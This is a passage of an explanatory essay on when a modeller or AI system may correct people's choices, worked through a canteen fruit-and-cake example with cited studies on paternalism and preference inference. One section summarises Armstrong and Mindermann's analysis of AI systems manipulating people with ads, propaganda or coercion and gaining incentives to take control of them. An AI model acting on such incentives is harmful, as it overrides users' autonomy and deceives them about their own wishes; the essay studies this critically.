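The best reply is that such standards still depend on people's preferences. If the user says, "Order me something I'd like", the assistant can't use a professional standard to decide between cake and fruit. It has to estimate what the user wants, probably from past orders, and so faces the same problems of noise, temptation and forgotten options. Preferences also matter when people negotiate the standards. What they agree to may depend on how someone frames the proposal, and there is reason to doubt the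 agreement if they would reject it once they understood it better. Fumagalli (2025) supports a broader version of this reply in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defending the view that welfare consists in the satisfaction of informed preferences, including against the objection about inner rational agents.

This reply shows that an assistant needs estimates of what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept that, because they object to treating preferences as the foundation of everything else, not to using them as evidence. The two views can lead to different actions when the assistant is fairly sure that the user would be happier with fruit, but the user has asked for cake. A system that only maximises its estimate of the user's utility would bring the fruit. A defender of preferences can add that users also want AI systems to do what they ask, and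 give that wish enough weight that the system brings the cake. But the developer then has to decide how much weight is enough, and past dessert orders provide little evidence about that.

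## Deciding whether to act on a corrected utility

A modeller can use a utility function to predict what a person will choose or to choose for them. Choosing for them magnifies small differences in utility. The canteen customer took fruit at 60 of 100 lunches and cake at the rest. If the fitted utility of fruit is even slightly higher than that of cake, a canteen that maximises utility will serve fruit every day. It would do the same if the customer had taken fruit 51 times or 99 times. An error in the fitted utilities that would barely affect a prediction can therefore change what the customer is served at every lunch.

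### Gain, loss and break-even

With β set to 1, the utility of fruit estimated from the pooled lunches is 0.405 higher than that of cake. If the customer always wants fruit and the 40 cakes are mistakes, serving only fruit gains 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.162 per lunch.

Now suppose the customer's appetite varies and they take whichever dessert is better that day. Free choice is then worth 0.916 per lunch, as in the earlier calculation, so serving only fruit loses 0.511. The loss is about three times the gain because the customer wants cake much more than fruit on the days they take it (by 0.511/0.4 = 1.28 on average).

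Let m be the probability that the cakes are mistakes. Serving only fruit is worthwhile on average if

m × 0.162 > (1 − m) × 0.511

which means that m must exceed 0.511/(0.511 + 0.162) = 0.76. The modeller has to be about 76% sure that the deviations are mistakes.

The same method works for other splits. If the customer takes their usual favourite on a share p of days, removing the other dessert produces a gain of (1 − p) × ln(p/(1 − p)) if the deviations are mistakes, and a loss of −ln(p) if they reflect appetite.

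| Share of days with the favourite | Gain if the rest are mistakes | Loss if appetite varies | How sure the modeller must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.162 | 0.511 | 76% |
| 80% | 0.277 | 0.223 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.220 | 0.105 | 32% |
| 95% | 0.147 | 0.051 | 26% |

The weakest assumption behind these thresholds is that both readings use the same utility scale. With β set to 1, the unit of utility depends on how careless the customer is in the first reading and on how much their appetite varies in the second, so the two units need not be equal. If a unit in the first reading is worth twice as much as one in the second, the threshold for the 60–40 split falls to 61%, and if it is worth half as much, the threshold rises to 86%. Observing more lunches wouldn't settle this, because we can estimate only β multiplied by the utility gap from choices.

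The 60–40 split comes from 100 lunches, so the long-run share of fruit could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which puts the threshold between about 59% and 99%. The calculation also leaves out the effect of displaying the cake and any value the customer places on being able to choose, and it depends on all the deviations having the same cause.

### When people do better by choosing for themselves

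Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, study the same decision for a whole population. They measure the loss from free choice by multiplying the probability of each choice by how much worse it is than the person's best option, and averaging over everyone. A common mistake can therefore matter less than a rare one. They complain that behavioural economists have done much more to show that people err than to measure the resulting losses. In one famous experiment, people chose differently between medical programmes depending on how the researchers worded the outcomes. But every programme saved 200 people out of 600 on average, so anyone who cared only about that average lost nothing by switching.

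In one of their models, people pick their best option with probability α and otherwise choose without regard to what they want. Suppose 60% of a canteen's customers like only fruit and 40% like only cake. The best rule is to serve everyone fruit, which satisfies 60% of them. If customers choose for themselves, and toss a coin when they aren't picking their best option, α + (1 − α) × 0.5 of them are satisfied. This is more than 60% whenever α is above 20%, so free choice does better than the rule as long as customers toss a coin at fewer than 80% of lunches.

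This is a strong result for free choice, but it assumes that lapses are random. Manski had shown earlier that little can be concluded about free choice without such an assumption. If the modeller knows only that fruit would satisfy 60% of people and cake 40%, free choice might satisfy everyone or no one, depending on whether people pick what they like or what they dislike.

The decision isn't simple even when β is known. Manski and Sheshinski give an example with three shops and three customers along one street, where each customer's utility falls with the square of the distance to the shop they visit. With the locations they use, the best policy when β is close to zero is to keep only the middle shop, which is a tolerable compromise for people who choose almost at random. When β is 1, it is better to close the middle shop and keep the other two, because the middle shop would mostly draw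 the outer customers away from shops that suit them better. When β is 3, customers choose well enough that all three should stay open. A modeller who took β to be 1 when it was really close to zero would therefore close the only shop that should stay open.

People may also know something that the modeller doesn't. A canteen customer who is very wrong about calories still knows whether they are hungry. A doctor sees the patient, while a panel that writes medical guidelines sees only the facts the guidelines cover. The doctor may misjudge the risks, but this matters only if it leads to the wrong treatment. If aggressive treatment makes sense above a 10% risk of disease, a doctor who believes the risk is 60% when it is 30% still chooses correctly.

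### Acting only when the error models agree

A cautious modeller can choose to act only if every plausible error model supports the action. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) includes the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. On any plausible account of what these visitors want, they don't want to be hit by a bus, so a bystander can pull them back without working out their utility function.

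The models differ on whether to remove the cake, so this rule would leave it where it is. But a written menu that mentions the cake without showing it may be a good choice under all of them, because it would help a customer who forgets about cake without tempting one who gives in to the sight of it. The main risk is to a customer who enjoys cake more after seeing it.

This caution leaves many real mistakes uncorrected. Whether the models agree depends on which ones the modeller counts as plausible. If the modeller includes one in which people always choose what they hate, the models will never agree on anything.

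### Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice ranking

Bernheim and Rangel's own ranking needs no error model. It ranks one option above another only if the first is *unambiguously chosen* over the second, meaning the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

The ranking can't be circular, however inconsistent the choices. Suppose it placed A above B, B above C and C above A, and the person had to choose from all three. They could not choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available. But people always choose something, so the ranking can't contain such a circle. It also never places one option below another if the person would choose the first from a set containing both, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking with this property compares more pairs.

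The drawback is that the ranking can't order fruit and cake in cases like the canteen. Bernheim and Rangel allow the modeller to narrow the welfare-relevant domain by dropping choices in which the person misperceived the options. But even if the modeller drops every lunch with the cake out of sight, the person still chose fruit 20 times and cake 30 times in the remaining lunches. A single mistaken choice in a thousand lunches would be enough to prevent a comparison.

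The ranking can also be wrong. If a customer prefers cake to fruit but the canteen always keeps the cake out of sight, they may never think of it and always take fruit. The ranking then puts fruit above cake, unless the modeller finds out that the customer wasn't thinking of cake and excludes those lunches from the data. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* reports an earlier proof that the method can infer the wrong preference when attention is limited.

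The modeller also has to decide which circumstances to ignore. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a circumstance would change if someone else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, and a hungry customer is hungry whoever orders lunch, so colour and hunger are part of what the person gets. A customer who takes cake when hungry and fruit otherwise is therefore not making conflicting choices. The time at which a person decides is part of the act of choosing, so the modeller should ignore it. An appetite that comes from seeing the cake is harder to classify, because the display is part of choosing but the appetite lasts through lunch. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences alone don't determine which conditions to exclude or what counts as full information, so every method of this kind relies on values from elsewhere.

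### Averaging over error models

A modeller who wants an answer in every case can give each error model a probability, work out what an action would gain or lose under each, and take the weighted average. Suppose the modeller puts 60% on the customer preferring fruit and taking cake by mistake, 20% on varying appetite, and 20% on the customer preferring cake by 0.405 but often forgetting it. Serving only fruit then changes average utility by

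0.6 × 0.162 − 0.2 × 0.511 − 0.2 × 0.162 = −0.037 per lunch

The cake should stay, even though removing it is better under the most likely model. Averaging across the models takes into account the size of the possible harm, which a modeller who picks only the best-fitting model would ignore.

However, if the models fit the choices equally well, their probabilities have to come from some other source. Averaging also again requires the models' utilities to be on a common scale. Doubling the utilities in the first model turns the loss of 0.037 into a gain of 0.060, although the model still predicts the same behaviour. A model with large enough utilities can dominate the average even if it is very unlikely.

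### Asking before acting

The value of an answer depends on how unsure the modeller is. A modeller who thinks the two original readings, mistakes and varying appetite, are equally likely would not remove the cake without asking. If the customer's answer would reveal which reading is right, the modeller could remove the cake only if the cakes were mistakes, which gains 0.5 × 0.162 = 0.081 per lunch on average. The answer is worth most when the probability that the cakes were mistakes is at the break-even point of 76%, where it gains 0.123 per lunch. Over 100 lunches, this is as much as having fruit instead of a mistaken cake 30 times, so even a fairly long conversation would be worthwhile.

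Real answers are less reliable. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choosing between one's own choices is another choice, which people also make under particular conditions. Someone who decides in the morning whether their morning or lunchtime self should pick dessert is still deciding in the morning. The modeller could ask them which of these decisions to respect, but the same question arises about that answer and every later one. Asking therefore helps most when it reveals a fact, such as that the customer didn't know there was cake.

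### Changing the default

Hiding the cake but letting people ask for it seems a safer compromise. The customer took cake at 60% of lunches when it was in sight and 20% when it was out of sight, so hiding it changes the customer's choice at 40% of lunches. The table compares hiding and removing the cake with displaying it every day. It uses the utility gaps fitted to each half of the data and treats any remaining deviations as slips.

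| | If the sight of cake tempts the customer | If the customer forgets cake they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the cake | Gain of 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.554 | Loss of 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.162 |
| Serve only fruit | Gain of 0.6 × 1.386 = 0.832 | Loss of 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.243 |

On these figures, hiding the cake has two-thirds of the possible benefit and two-thirds of the possible harm of serving only fruit. Both policies help on average if the probability of temptation is above 23%, so the milder one needs equally strong evidence. With the milder policy, though, a customer who badly wants cake one day can still get it. Requests for cake also continue to provide evidence about what customers want, so the canteen can discover if it was wrong, which it couldn't do if it served only fruit.

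Asking may also be a real burden. Manski and Sheshinski describe a model by Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck in which people act as if every option except the default carried a penalty. Part of the penalty is real, such as time or embarrassment, and the rest is a mistake. If customers avoid asking because the queue is long, hiding the cake makes everyone who wants it worse off. If they wrongly think that asking is a nuisance, they lose only the cake. Their choices may look the same in both cases.

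### When an AI system overrides a person

These calculations take what a person wants as given. An AI system that can influence people may be able to score better by changing their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from the sales that they really like the products.

To analyse this, they imagine a system that must choose between leaving a person alone and making them perfectly maximise some other reward function, which the system picks. It could do this through propaganda, drugs or even coercive brain surgery. Suppose the person used to choose fruit and now eats cake at every meal. They might still be rational and now want cake, or they might still want fruit but have been forced by the system to act against their wishes. Both explanations fit everything the person does.

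Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to express the difference. Given a reward function R and an account of how the person plans, a system's action *overrides* the person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret under R. High regret means that they do much worse by R than they would have after the best action open to the system.

By this definition, serving only fruit in the canteen has a regret of 0.511 per lunch if varying appetite explains the cake lunches, and leaving the customer alone has a regret of 0.162 if those lunches are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that there is "no natural zero or default", so failing to make a person perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. This is odd, because most people would say that a canteen director who does nothing has overridden nobody. The definition measures how badly people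 end up by their own standards, not whether anyone interfered with them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

They also show that averaging over reward functions can reward overriding. Suppose a rational person left alone achieves a value of 10 by their real reward function. The system could instead make them obsessed with something easy, such as collecting stamps on a loyalty card. They would then achieve 9.5 by their real reward function and 100 by the new one. If the system gives a probability of just 1% to the idea that the person truly wants whatever they pursue after the change, overriding them has an expected value of

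0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4

This is more than 10, so the system overrides them. The developer could try to prevent this by judging every action by what the person wanted beforehand, but then the system would also treat a genuine change of mind as an error.

A system can have an incentive to take control from an irrational person even if it is right about everything. If the person gets a reward of 8 when left alone, but would get 10 by maximising their own reward function perfectly, the system gains 2 by taking control. Better estimates of what the person wants would not remove this incentive, so the developer has to give weight to the person's control over their own life or forbid some methods outright.

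### Signs that a correction imposes the modeller's values

One warning sign is that *the corrections all favour one outcome*. For a single customer with a fixed preference for fruit, every mistake is a cake, so this proves nothing. But across hundreds of customers with different tastes, some should be taking fruit by mistake. A model that changes 2,000 cakes to fruit and hardly any fruit to cake probably reflects somebody's views on nutrition. (Some real mistakes do all go one way, such as overpaying for electricity.)

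In *What Motivates Paternalism*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) found this kind of one-sidedness in an experiment. Their subjects decided which combinations of money now and money in six months another person could choose from. When one option paid nothing now and 15 later, 31% of subjects withheld an option that paid 4 now and 2 later, although they could have advised against it instead. Most restrictions forced people to be more patient. Subjects imposed slightly more patience when all the payments were in the future, so protecting others from the temptation of immediate money doesn't seem to have been their aim. Those who were more patient themselves also imposed more patience on others, and subjects generally believed that their restrictions helped.

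It is also a bad sign if *the people affected reject the correction*, especially after they have seen the evidence for it. In Krawczyk and Woźny's *An experiment on temptation and attitude towards paternalism*, 199 people in Warsaw decided whether another participant's free lunch would be a burger, turkey or the participant's own choice. Two-thirds left the choice open, 20.1% imposed turkey and 12.6% imposed the burger. Each participant also decided how much of 5 zloty to give the person who had set the menu for them, depending on which menu that person had set. On average, participants gave the most for free choice. But those who had restricted someone else gave 1 zloty less for free choice than for the restriction they liked best, while the others gave about half a zloty more. So a modeller who welcomes restrictions shouldn't assume that other people will. Rejection isn't conclusive, since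 a person with an addiction may reject help they are later grateful for.

Sometimes the result depends on one untested assumption. In the canteen example, assuming that the customer remembers the cake on one third of the days instead of one half reverses the ranking. A modeller who picks one half without checking has therefore also picked the conclusion that the customer wants fruit. Subjects in the experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues made a similar assumption when they overestimated how many people would choose as they did. Patient and impatient subjects expected their restrictions to affect others about equally often, although the patient ones imposed stricter limits. They could have checked by watching what people chose without restrictions.

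The most serious sign is that *no behaviour could count against the correction*. Suppose the modeller says that a customer who takes fruit wants fruit, and that one who takes cake has given in to temptation. If the customer says they prefer cake, the modeller calls this an excuse, and if they complain when the cake disappears, the modeller takes this as a sign of how strong the temptation was. This theory fits everything the customer could do, as Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner does, so the fact that it explains the lunches is no evidence for it. A modeller can avoid this problem by writing down beforehand what would change their mind. For example, they might agree to put the cake back on display if the customer, ordering from a written menu on a full stomach, still asks for it more than half the time.
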